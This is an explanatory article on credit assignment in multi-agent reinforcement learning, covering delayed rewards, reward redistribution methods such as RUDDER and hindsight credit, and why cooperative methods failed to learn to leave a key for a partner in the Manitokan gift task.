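# Learning to help when help costs now and pays the group later: credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

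## What credit assignment is, and why a gift is hard to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being shown the correct behaviour. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that behaviour with good scores becomes more frequent. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier events caused a good score. When several programs learn side by side, the problem also includes working out whose behaviour caused it.

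Handing over a tool is hard to learn because the reward comes late and depends on another agent. Suppose one warehouse robot (the giver) holds the only cutting tool, and another (the recipient) stands in front of a sealed crate. If the giver hands over the tool, the recipient can open the crate, and both score higher. But the crate opens many steps later, and only if the recipient has learned what the tool is for. Until then, the giver has lost a tool and gained nothing. Programs in this position often fail to learn to give, even when giving would leave them better off.

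### Agents, returns and policy gradients

The learning program is the *agent*, and its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*. In chess, for example, the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and no reward before the game ends (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*).

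Training aims at a high total over the episode, so it works with the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, to the return at the start.

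A *policy gradient* method turns returns into learning. For each action that the agent took, the method computes the small change in the network's parameters that would make this action more probable, and multiplies the change by the return that followed. In symbols, the update is proportional to

return × ∇ log π(action | observation),

where π is the policy and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. Over many episodes, actions that tend to precede high returns become more frequent.

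The return on its own is a crude multiplier, because an agent in a lucky position earns a high return whatever it does. Many methods therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The average usually comes from a *critic*, a learned estimate of future return used to judge actions during training.

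### Which action, and whose

*Temporal credit assignment* means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions. The survey illustrates it with a small maze in which the agent makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it reaches the square worth 1. The later choices also precede the reward but contribute nothing to it, so a perfect critic would give them an advantage of zero. An agent has to learn this from a limited number of episodes, and the more that happens between the decisive action and the reward, the more possible causes it has to rule out. Pignatelli and colleagues define credit as the influence of an action on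 an outcome, and note that researchers still disagree on how to measure that influence.

The standard model for several learning agents is a *Markov game*. All agents act at each time step, the next state of the world depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. Often an agent sees only part of the world, such as the few squares around it. When each agent sees only part of the world and all receive the same reward, the model is a *Dec-POMDP* (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process).

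Agent credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions caused a shared reward. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources on a grid, and each resource that either one collects adds 1 to the reward of both. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it in the same time step that agent B picks one up elsewhere. Agent A receives +1, so its update makes walking away from resources more likely. The same difficulty arises when the agents are language models. *COSAC* (2026), which deals with teams whose members act in a fixed order and share one reward, calls the credit "underdetermined" because a single number has to account for several contributions.

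A gift combines the two problems. The reward comes long after the gift and depends on what the recipient does in between. A critic that has learned to account for the delay still has to predict the recipient's choices.

### When a gift pays the giver

Even an agent that knows what its gift will do may not give, because giving does not increase its own reward. In a *social dilemma*, each agent can gain by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. If the recipient keeps everything in the crate, the giver has no reason to part with the tool, and with a better learning method it will only learn this sooner. The remedy is to change how rewards are divided among the agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures the gap between individual and collective incentives in such games and applies *reward exchange*, in which each agent keeps a fixed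 part of its reward and gives the rest to the others.

A short calculation separates the two causes. Let c be what the giver loses at the time of the gift, measured in reward: the steps spent on the handover, for instance, or what the tool would have earned in the meantime. Let d be the number of time steps until the group reward arrives, R the part of that reward that goes to the giver, and p the chance that the recipient uses the gift. Assume that the group reward never comes without the gift. Keeping the tool then adds nothing to the giver's return. Giving it away subtracts c at once and, with probability p, adds R after d steps, which discounting shrinks to γᵈR. On average the gift pays when

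γᵈ · p · R > c.

If the group reward sometimes comes without the gift, p stands for the increase in its probability that the gift brings.

Suppose c = 0.1, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and d = 50. The discounted reward is 0.605, so p must exceed 0.1 / 0.605, or about 0.165. If the recipient uses the tool nine times in ten, the giver's net gain is about 0.44 per gift. Tripling the delay to 150 steps raises the threshold for p to 0.45. Keeping the delay at 50 but cutting the giver's share of the reward to a quarter raises it to 0.66. If the giver's share falls below 0.165, the threshold exceeds 1, so the incentive to give is missing however skilled the recipient is. If the inequality holds for a trained recipient but the agents still do not learn to give, the failure is one of learning.

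Such failures are easy to produce because the recipient starts untrained. Suppose that at first it uses the tool in one case out of twenty, so that p = 0.05. Giving the tool away then lowers the giver's reward by 0.1 and returns only 0.03 on average. The policy gradient reflects the recipient's current skill, so it makes giving rarer. The recipient gets less practice, and the giver stops giving before the recipient has learned. Giving is also slow to recover. The expected policy gradient for an action contains the probability of that action as a factor, so a giver that hands over the tool in one episode out of a thousand gathers evidence about giving at the same rate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the general difficulty as a moving target, because every agent adapts to partners whose policies are also changing.

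Agents can fall into this trap even when helping requires no sacrifice. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game with a single state, two agents and a common reward. Each agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*. The reward is 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. If the partner chooses *a* with probability q, then choosing *a* earns 2q on average and choosing *b* earns 1 − q, so *a* is the better choice only when q is above one third. When both agents start with a probability of choosing *a* below one third, the gradient pushes them towards *b*, where they stay and earn half the reward they could have had. This happens even though neither agent can gain from the other's loss and both see everything.

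In this small game, two agents choosing at random would learn the better action, because they would start at one half, which is above the threshold. But using a gift is rarely a single choice between two options. The recipient has to find the tool, pick it up, carry it to the right place and apply it there, and a random policy completes that sequence far less often than one time in three.

Researchers call this pattern *relative overgeneralization*. Agents settle on a worse joint outcome because their part in it earns more reward when the partner behaves arbitrarily. For a giver, keeping the tool is the safer choice because the result depends less on what the partner does. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that policy gradient methods are susceptible to this problem in games with continuous actions. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025)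 demonstrates it in a small experiment. Two agents on a grid would do best to move to one particular square as fast as possible, but another square, worth less, is less sensitive to what the partner does. Agents trained with the ordinary algorithm ended up spending most of their time on the safer square. An update biased towards high-reward outcomes helped them reach the better one.

Training can also get stuck when agents observe only part of the state. Zhang and colleagues construct a second example, in which no agent's policy can depend on the full state. The gradient can then vanish, halting training, at a point where at least one agent would gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. They also prove that a strong bonus for randomness in the policies can restore convergence to the best solution, though only for the objective that includes the bonus.

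### What a shared reward costs

An obvious way to supply the missing incentive is to give every agent the same team reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues compare common and individual rewards for a pair of foraging agents that lose a little reward with every time step. Under a common reward, the best plan is to divide the resources between them and finish quickly. Under individual rewards, an agent's best plan can be to go first for the resource nearest its partner, even if the whole job then takes longer. The common reward removes this conflict, but it also makes the reward the giver learns from depend on every teammate's luck and mistakes.

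Suppose that each of N agents adds an independent random part with variance 0.25 to the team return, and that giving raises the expected team return by 0.1. The giver compares the average team return over n episodes in which it gave with the average over n episodes in which it did not. The team return has variance 0.25N, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2 × 0.25N / n. The standard error, or typical chance deviation, of that difference is the square root, √(0.5N / n). For the effect of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for telling an effect from chance, n must be 200N. A team of two therefore needs 400 episodes of each kind, and a team of eight needs 1,600. Dividing the team return by N does not help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

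The same formula shows why a gift can go unlearned even when the giver gives up nothing. With c = 0, the inequality holds for any p above zero, so the giver always has an incentive. But with an untrained recipient at p = 0.05, the expected gain is only 0.03. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a team of two now needs about 4,400 per action and a team of eight about 17,500. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) gives an example in its Manitokan task, where leaving a key for a partner carries no penalty, yet standard methods still failed to learn to do it.

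Measurements also show the noise growing with team size, even though real agents do not run two separate batches of episodes and their teammates' contributions are seldom independent. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) split the variance of one agent's gradient estimate into a part from its own exploration and a part from the other agents that grows with N − 1. They then measured the total variance in a one-step game in which each agent assigns a unit of demand to one of N resources and all share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose almost in proportion to the number of agents, from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500. Their method limits the noise by adding guidance from an engineering model of what a well-run system looks like, such as balanced loads across servers. Someone has to write that model, which is harder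 when it is unclear whether a gift will help anyone.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that, in a simple cooperative example with two actions per agent, the chance of a gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient also falls, but the useful signal shrinks faster than the noise, so variance alone doesn't explain why learning gets harder.

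*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) gives a lower bound on the number of trials any method needs to learn from a team reward alone. In its example, n agents each choose once between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0. The learner sees only the average reward over all agents, which can take n + 1 values. After m trials it has seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ reward sequences, and it must use that sequence to pick a good policy from 2ⁿ candidates, so the number of trials has to grow roughly in proportion to n. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one traffic measurement per day, learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. If the learner sees each agent's reward separately, a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of n can be enough.

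In the favourable result, the learner uses the separate rewards as information while still maximizing their sum, so the result doesn't show that each agent should simply learn from its own reward. Bagnell and Ng also tested a policy gradient method in which each agent learned from its local reward alone. It learned much faster than the version with the global reward, but it was not guaranteed to reach the cooperative optimum. This is a serious problem for gifts, since the benefit of a gift may appear entirely in someone else's reward. Individual rewards give a clear signal but may not reward the giver at all. A team reward includes the gift's benefit, but makes it harder to tell which agent's action produced it. Most of the methods that researchers have tried on gifts are attempts at a compromise between individual and team rewards.

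Four questions help to tell whether the incentive or the learning is at fault. Who gives up reward for the gift, and how much? This sets c, which may be zero. How long is the delay? A longer delay shrinks the discounted reward and leaves more intervening actions to rule out as its cause. Who can see the gift? Malenfant and Richards give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free. The driver who finds it benefits without knowing that anyone held back, and so has no act to credit or return. Who receives the reward? This determines R, the giver's own share, and how many other agents' behaviour affects the reward from which the giver learns.

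## Linking an early act to a late reward when there is one agent

An agent that gives a gift is rewarded late, and only if a partner uses the gift. Much of the research on late rewards studies a single agent with no partner. Because that agent does everything itself, a missing incentive or an unskilled recipient cannot explain a failure to learn. The standard test is *key-to-door*, from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018).

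An episode has three phases. The agent first spends 5 seconds in a small maze that contains a key. It picks up the key by touching it, but earns no points for this. The agent then spends 30 seconds in another room, where every apple it collects earns 5 points. In the last phase, it stands in a corridor in front of a locked door with 10 points behind it, and the door opens only if the agent picked up the key. At 15 steps a second, the apple phase puts at least 450 steps between the key and the door, and the rewards for apples don't depend on the key.

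### Why ordinary methods miss the key

With a discount factor of 0.96, the 10 points behind the door are worth about 0.0000001 when the agent could take the key. A discount factor of 0.998 preserves about 4 of the 10 points, but it also preserves the apple points, which vary from episode to episode. Each of the 120 free squares in the apple room holds an apple with probability 0.3. An agent that collects every apple earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25.

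The key is worth 10 points at most, so variation in the reward from apples easily hides its effect. Without discounting, an agent that always opens the door when it has the key needs about 50 episodes with the key and 50 without for the 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. If an untrained agent gets through the door in only one of five episodes with the key, the average difference falls to 2 points, and it needs 1,260 episodes of each kind.

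Hung and colleagues tested the effect of this noise. They made a larger share of the apples worthless and raised the value of the rest to compensate, which changed the variance of the reward but not its average. An agent with little discounting and no special memory learned to fetch the key despite the delay when the variance was 25, but did steadily worse as the variance rose to 361.

A critic also learns slowly over long delays. It is usually trained by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each state's estimate a fraction of the way towards the next reward plus the next state's estimate. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, the fraction is one tenth, and the only reward is 10, at the door. The first success raises the estimate for the last state before the reward to 1. The second raises the estimate one state further back to 0.1, and the third raises the one before that to 0.01.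 The key is hundreds of steps back, so its estimate changes only after hundreds of successes, and then by a tiny amount. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the critic grows exponentially with the delay. Many algorithms pass rewards back over several steps at once, but in the paper's experiments these also fell further behind as the delay grew.

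### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER, short for return decomposition for delayed rewards, replaces a late reward with earlier ones. A recurrent network, which reads the episode step by step and can store what it has read, learns to predict the total reward of the whole episode. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its new reward:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

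In a small version of key-to-door, the agent picks up the key in one episode out of five and always opens the door when it has the key, which earns 10 points. On the way to the door, it passes through two rooms. Each room has a 50% chance of holding an apple worth 5 points, which the agent always takes. The agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. At the start, the expected total is 7 points, with 2 from the door and 5 from the apples. One episode might run as follows.

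| Event | Predicted total | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 7 | 7 |
| Agent picks up the key | 15 | +8 |
| First room has an apple | 17.5 | +2.5 |
| Second room has no apple | 15 | −2.5 |
| Agent opens the door | 15 | 0 |

The pickup now earns 8 points immediately. If the agent had walked past the key, the prediction would have dropped from 7 to 5, giving a reward of −2. The two rewards differ by 10 points, the value of the key, and luck with the apples no longer affects this difference. Opening the door earns no additional reward because this agent never fails to do it.

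Predictions contain errors, so the method adds the difference between the actual and predicted total reward at the end of the episode. Each episode therefore keeps its original total, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the redistribution is poor.

One task used to test RUDDER resembles helping, in that an early loss brings a larger gain later. An agent on a grid can open with two particular moves that lose it 50 points immediately and bring 150 points at the end of a 20-step episode. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. Agents trained with RUDDER learned to take the loss much faster than agents trained with the comparison methods, and the gap widened as the delay grew. Adding RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, gave a higher final score than PPO alone in 29 of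 52 Atari games and a lower one in 23. The benefit was modest overall but considerable in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. RUDDER's extra network takes time to train, works poorly on very long episodes, and can produce spurious rewards. Some later methods use simpler rules. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that fits the return using random subsets of steps.

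Hung and colleagues' own remedy, *temporal value transport*, relies on the agent's memory. The agent stores a summary of every step. When it stands at the door it has to predict its coming reward, and it learns to do so by looking up whether it took the key. Whenever it draws on a memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of the remembered step:

bonus = α × w × V

V is the reward the agent predicts after the lookup, w is the share of its attention that falls on the remembered step, and α is a constant, set to 0.9 in one experiment. Suppose the agent took the key at step 40. At step 530 it faces the door, predicts 8 points, and puts 60% of its attention on step 40. That step receives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.6 × 8, or about 4.3 points. The most recent 25 steps receive no bonus, since ordinary discounting can credit those.

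Hung and colleagues compared four agents on key-to-door, and only the one with value transport learned to fetch the key reliably. It also solved a longer task in which the key opened a door to a coloured square, and the agent had to pick out the same colour after another round of collecting apples. In that task, value transport passed value back in two stages, from the final choice to seeing the square, and from there to picking up the key. The agent still had to pick up the key by accident a few times before it could learn to do so deliberately. On some tasks without long delays, value transport made the agent slightly worse because it passed value back to steps that had not contributed to the reward.

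The method also moves the predicted value as a whole, without working out how much of it each earlier step explains. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, criticize it on this ground and fit a model of the reward instead:

reward now ≈ b(current state) + g(current state) × [c(earlier state 1) + c(earlier state 2) + …]

The term b is the part of the reward that the current state accounts for. Each c is the contribution of one earlier state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether those contributions count. At the door, g is near 1, and the model can match the reward only by giving a large c to the state in which the agent took the key. Because c can be computed without knowing what comes later, the agent can receive it as a bonus, called the *synthetic return*, as soon as it takes the key.

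Raposo and colleagues tested this on a grid version of key-to-door, with 15 steps to find the key, 60 steps among apples worth 1 point each, and 10 steps to reach a door worth 5. The standard agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key consistently. With synthetic returns, the same agent learned both, and the bonus spiked when it picked up the key. In the Atari game *Skiing*, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, the agent with synthetic returns reached human performance with 25 times fewer steps than the previous record holder. That figure comes from its best runs, and results varied considerably between runs. The model also has no way to determine which earlier state gets the credit when several predict the same reward equally well, a weakness that matters for gifts.

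### Judging an action by its outcome

The methods so far work out how much reward an early step predicts. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and estimate how likely it is that the agent had taken a given action, now that the outcome is known. Call this probability h, and compare it with π, the probability with which the policy chooses the action in the first place. If h equals π, the outcome gives no information about the action, and the action gets no credit for it. Leaving out any reward the action earns immediately, its advantage is the average over episodes of

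(h/π − 1) × discounted later reward,

summed over all later rewards.

In the miniature task, the agent takes the key with probability 0.2, but it has always taken the key when the door opens, so h is 1. The ratio h/π is therefore 5, and the 10 points are multiplied by h/π − 1 = 4. The door opens in a fifth of all episodes, so the average is 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8. For walking past the key, h is 0 and the factor is −1, so the average is −2. Both values match the RUDDER example. The apples appear equally often with and without the key, so their ratio is 1, their factor is 0, and they drop out of the sum. An episode also provides information about actions the agent didn't take, because the formula applies to every available action.

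Learning h is an ordinary classification problem in which a network predicts the earlier action from a later state. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on very small problems, averaging over 100 runs. In one, the first choice determines whether the final reward is good or bad, and all the states in between look alike. A critic that updated over three steps could not learn the task. Using the full return worked until they added random rewards along the way. With those random rewards, hindsight credit based on later states performed best. A variant that used the total return instead of later states did no better than the ordinary method, because it had to model all the noise in that total.

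Conditioning on states can bring back the noise from the apples. Suppose the state in the apple room shows whether the agent is carrying the key, so the network can infer the earlier choice from it. In episodes with the key, h/π is 5 and each apple is weighted by 4 in the credit for taking the key. In the other episodes, each apple is weighted by −1. These contributions cancel on average (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), but not within any single episode.

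In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) measure an action's contribution to a reward by estimating whether the agent would still have received it after a different action. They call this method *counterfactual contribution analysis*, or COCOA. An agent collects apples with or without the key, so picking up the key gets no credit for them, even if the key is visible in the agent's hand. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar aim. It subtracts a baseline that takes later events into account, so that factors outside the agent's control affect the update less.

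### World models and language models

Recent work continues along both lines. *Look Back* (2026) uses counterfactual world models, which generate alternative versions of an episode the agent has played. On a simplified key-to-door task, the method scored 95.83% when the real simulator generated the alternatives, and its results varied much less between runs than COCOA's. With a learned world model, it needed two real episodes per update instead of eight, because the model expanded each into a group of four. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) redistributes reward to concentrate credit on the actions that caused it, without changing which policy is best. *SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the activity of a spiking neural network to help spread an end-of-episode reward over the steps of simulated walking and swimming.

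All of these systems have to learn from experience which events matter. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) instead gets much of this knowledge from a language model, which it calls an *explanatory world model*. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the paper's experiments, reads what happened in an episode, identifies the earlier events that explain each outcome, and gives each event a weight. A fixed procedure then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this step to credit the events that explain those events, without changing the total reward.

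The examples are episodes of *Crafter*, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The agent receives 4 points at the end of an episode: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first round of explanation moves the points to the moments of those three achievements. The second moves some of those points further back, to placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, which had earned nothing before. Collecting wood ends up with the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8 points, because the later achievements depended on it.

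The main Crafter experiment used only the first round and varied the maximum episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps. PPO stayed close to random play throughout. LaRe, a 2025 method in which a language model helps build a learned reward, did about as well as the explanations at 150 steps but only half as well at 1,000. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items into new ones, all methods solved the tasks that took two combinations. When the tasks took three, the explanations came close to an oracle given the true recipes, LaRe barely learned, and PPO did little better than chance.

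These are large improvements over methods that have to find every connection by trial and error. But a language model can largely guess the logic of these games from general knowledge, such as that a pickaxe helps to get stone, so the results are weaker evidence about environments with unfamiliar rules.

### When another agent has to open the door

In a two-agent version of key-to-door, the giver loses 1 point in missed apples by handing over the key, the recipient opens the door, and both receive the 10 points. While the recipient is untrained and opens the door in one of twenty attempts, a perfect version of RUDDER would credit the giver with half a point at the handover. This credit is correct but smaller than the point lost, so the giver stops handing over the key before the recipient has learned to use it.

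The value of the gift also changes as the recipient learns. A single agent has a mild form of this problem because its own later behaviour changes during training, so Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their estimate of h alongside the policy. With a partner, the recipient's behaviour changes too, in ways the giver doesn't control and often can't observe. If the recipient improves until it opens the door nine times in ten, the gift is worth 9 points, but a predictor trained on old episodes still credits it with only half a point. RUDDER can make this worse because it stores episodes with surprising rewards and trains on them repeatedly, and some of them would show outdated behaviour by the recipient.

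The predictor can also give an act too much credit. Suppose it has learned that the gift is worth 9 points, but the recipient then starts collecting apples and ignores the door. The giver still receives 9 points when it hands over the gift. RUDDER subtracts them at the end of the episode, which keeps the total correct, but the giver must then connect a late penalty to an early act, which is the problem the method was meant to remove. Temporal value transport and synthetic returns have no such correction, so their bonuses stay wrong until the agent has relearned the predictions behind them.

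Hindsight ratios are more reliable when the door never opens without a gift. Every opening then follows a gift, however skilled the recipient is, so the ratio stays correct as the recipient learns. The ratio can become wrong if the recipient has another way to open the door. Suppose the giver hands over the key in a fifth of episodes, and the recipient opens the door in 90% of episodes with the gift and in 10% without it, by finding a spare key. The door opens in 26% of all episodes, 69% of those openings follow a gift, and h/π is about 3.5. This correctly gives the gift an advantage of 6.4 points. If the recipient then learns to find the spare key and opens the door in 90% of episodes with or without the gift, the gift no longer helps and the ratio should be 1. Until the network's estimate is updated, the old ratio applies to far more openings than before and credits the gift with about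 22 points, more than twice the reward for opening the door.

Explanations from a language model look more promising here, because the model explains each episode separately and doesn't rely on the recipient's earlier habits. Tracing the reward back to the open door, and the open door back to the handover, has the same form as tracing stone back to the pickaxe and the pickaxe back to wood. The model could also recognize that the recipient used a spare key, if the episode's record includes it. But if only the recipient earns the 10 points, crediting them to the giver changes which agent receives the reward, and thus the incentives, whereas moving one agent's reward to a different time does not.

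None of these experiments includes a second learning agent, and no published study appears to have tested the methods in their single-agent form on a task where one learner hands something to another. The closest evidence comes from related work. Malenfant and Richards ran a single-agent control in their study of hidden gifts, and other researchers have extended reward redistribution to whole teams. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the counterfactual comparison to the agents themselves by measuring how the joint result changes when one is removed.

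## One key and several doors: a task on which cooperative methods failed

The Manitokan task puts two learning agents into a version of key-to-door with a single key. Each agent has its own door, and the largest reward comes only when both doors are open, so the agent that uses the key first has to leave it for the other. Malenfant described an early version in *Mācistan*, a talk from December 2024, and Malenfant and Richards presented the full study at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026. They tested nine learning methods, most of them designed for cooperation. In the basic task, agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

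### The practice behind the name

The task's name comes from a practice of Plains Indigenous peoples in North America, which Malenfant and Richards cite from Barkwell's *Manitokanac* (2015). A *manitohkan* is a carved wooden figure where people leave and take gifts. The Métis Museum's *Métis Mythology and Folklore* associates such figures with Cree practices and with the Midewiwin religion of the Saulteaux and Ojibwa, whose members brought clothing and other gifts as prayers for health and good fortune. In one account it reprints, people take something from the gifts around the figure and leave another gift or some tobacco. In another, the anthropologist Robert Brightman describes canned goods, dishes, cigarettes and a knife in front of figures near trapline cabins. The Métis have a related tradition, the giving tree, in which travellers left food or utensils beside a trail, and anyone who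 took something had to leave something for the next person.

The computer task keeps the idea of leaving something useful for a person who isn't there to see it, without the religious meaning or the duty to give in return. Even here the likeness is partial, because a traveller who finds canned food under a carved figure knows that somebody left it, while an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner dropped it or it has been there since the start.

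### The rules

The grid has 4×4 cells. At the start of each episode, the program places the agents, the key and the two doors at random. Each agent sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it and chooses among six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up the key, drop it, and open the door. The episode ends when both doors are open or after 150 steps. An agent that opens its own door immediately receives a reward of 0.5. When both doors are open, each agent receives a further 1.0.

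In a successful episode, agent 1 finds the key, carries it to its door and opens it, which earns 0.5. It then drops the key. Agent 2 finds the key, picks it up and opens the second door. This earns agent 2 0.5, and at the same moment each agent receives 1.0 because both doors have been opened, so both finish with 1.5. If agent 1 had kept the key, it would have finished with 0.5 and agent 2 with nothing.

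Agent 1 gives up no reward by dropping the key after using it, because its door is already open and there is no penalty for each time step. In the inequality from the first section, c is 0 and R is 1. Even if the second door opens 20 steps after the drop, the giver's reward, discounted at 0.99 per step, is still 0.82. A missing incentive therefore can't explain why agents fail to drop the key. But as Malenfant and Richards point out, agents aren't penalised for keeping it either, so nothing in the giver's immediate reward favours the drop.

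Timing makes the drop harder to learn. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door puts its 0.5 at risk, so the same action is harmful early in the episode and helpful later. In the basic version, the agent receives no explicit signal that its door is open or that it is holding the key, so it has to infer both from memory.

### How the tested methods assign credit

Three of the nine methods are forms of *value factorization*, which builds on Q-learning. A *Q-value* is an estimate of the return that will follow an action, and a trained agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. A team could learn a Q-value for every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, two agents have 36 combinations and eight agents have about 1.7 million. Value factorization instead learns separate Q-values for each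 agent and computes the team's value from them.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them:

team value = Q₁(agent 1's history and action) + Q₂(agent 2's history and action)

During training, the method compares this sum with the team's reward and corrects both parts. Afterwards each agent can act alone, because choosing its own highest Q-value also maximizes the sum. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced VDN to deal with two problems. An agent that learns by itself from a team reward may get credit for something its teammate did out of sight. If a single controller learns for both agents, one of them can become a *lazy agent*, which contributes little while its teammate earns the reward. In the paper's football example, the weaker of two players learns to stop shooting because its shots turn out worse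 for the team. VDN did much better than both independent learners and a single controller on a range of two-player maze tasks.

But the value of a gift is not a sum of separate values. The table shows the collective reward each agent receives once the giver has opened its own door.

| | Recipient tries to use the key | Recipient ignores the key |
|---|---|---|
| Giver drops the key | 1 | 0 |
| Giver keeps the key | 0 | 0 |

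If the values in the table were a sum of one term per agent, switching from keeping the key to dropping it would add the same amount in both columns. Here it adds 1 in the left column and nothing in the right. If each agent makes either choice half the time, independently of the other, the closest sum has 0.75 and 0.25 in the top row and 0.25 and −0.25 in the bottom row. These values are wrong, but dropping the key is still worth 0.5 more than keeping it in both columns.

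This margin equals the probability that the recipient uses the key. If an untrained recipient uses it one time in twenty, the margin is only 0.05, which estimation errors can easily hide. VDN therefore undervalues the gift early in training for the same reason an ordinary policy gradient does.

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which can combine the Q-values in any way as long as raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's value. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) compared it with VDN in a small game. The first agent chooses between a branch that always gives a reward of 7 and one in which the reward depends on both agents' next actions. The four possible rewards in the second branch are 0, 1, 1 and 8. VDN estimated the reward of 8 at only 6.51, so it chose the branch that gives 7, while QMIX estimated all four rewards correctly and received 8.

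QMIX can also represent the gift table exactly. If each agent's Q-value is 1 for helping and 0 for not helping, the team's value can be the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, which is 1 if both agents help and 0 otherwise. The table alone can't explain why QMIX failed. Partial observation is a more plausible cause. Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX may be unable to represent the team's value when agents see only part of the state, because an agent may then rank its own actions wrongly. In this task, an agent that doesn't know whether its door is open can't reliably rank dropping the key against keeping it.

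QTRAN learns an unrestricted team value alongside a VDN-style sum. The sum only has to match the team value at the best combination of actions and not fall below it elsewhere. In the gift table, summing values of 0.5 for each helpful choice and 0 for the others would meet both conditions. According to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the journal version of the QMIX paper, enforcing these conditions exactly takes too much computation, and the approximation QTRAN uses instead is hard to train on complex tasks.

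Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) use a single critic for the whole team. To judge an agent's action, COMA compares the critic's estimate with the average estimate over all the actions that the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose them. The other agents' actions stay fixed:

advantage for agent 1 = Q(action 1, action 2) − average over a of Q(a, action 2)

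Suppose the giver drops the key with probability 0.2, and the critic predicts a collective reward of 0.9 after a drop and 0 otherwise. The average over the giver's actions is 0.18, so dropping has an advantage of 0.72. The comparison holds fixed only what the recipient does in the same time step. The recipient uses the key later, which affects the advantage only through the critic's prediction. With an untrained recipient, the correct prediction after a drop might be 0.05, which leaves an advantage of 0.04.

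Two more methods, multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) and independent PPO (IPPO), build on PPO, which limits how much one batch of experience can change a policy. With the limit that Malenfant and Richards used, once the probability of dropping the key has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, the same batch gives no further incentive to raise it. MAPPO trains a central critic on information from all the agents, while IPPO trains each agent separately. Neither method explicitly divides the shared reward among the agents, but MAPPO's critic can still help a giver. If the critic has learned that a key lying near agent 2 tends to lead to two open doors, its estimate of future reward rises soon after the drop, well before the reward arrives.

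MAVEN extends QMIX with a random signal that all agents share throughout an episode, so that they coordinate their exploration. Stateful Active Facilitator (SAF) gives the agents a learned communication channel and a set of policies to choose from. The ninth method is an ordinary policy gradient with a critic.

### Fewer successes than random play

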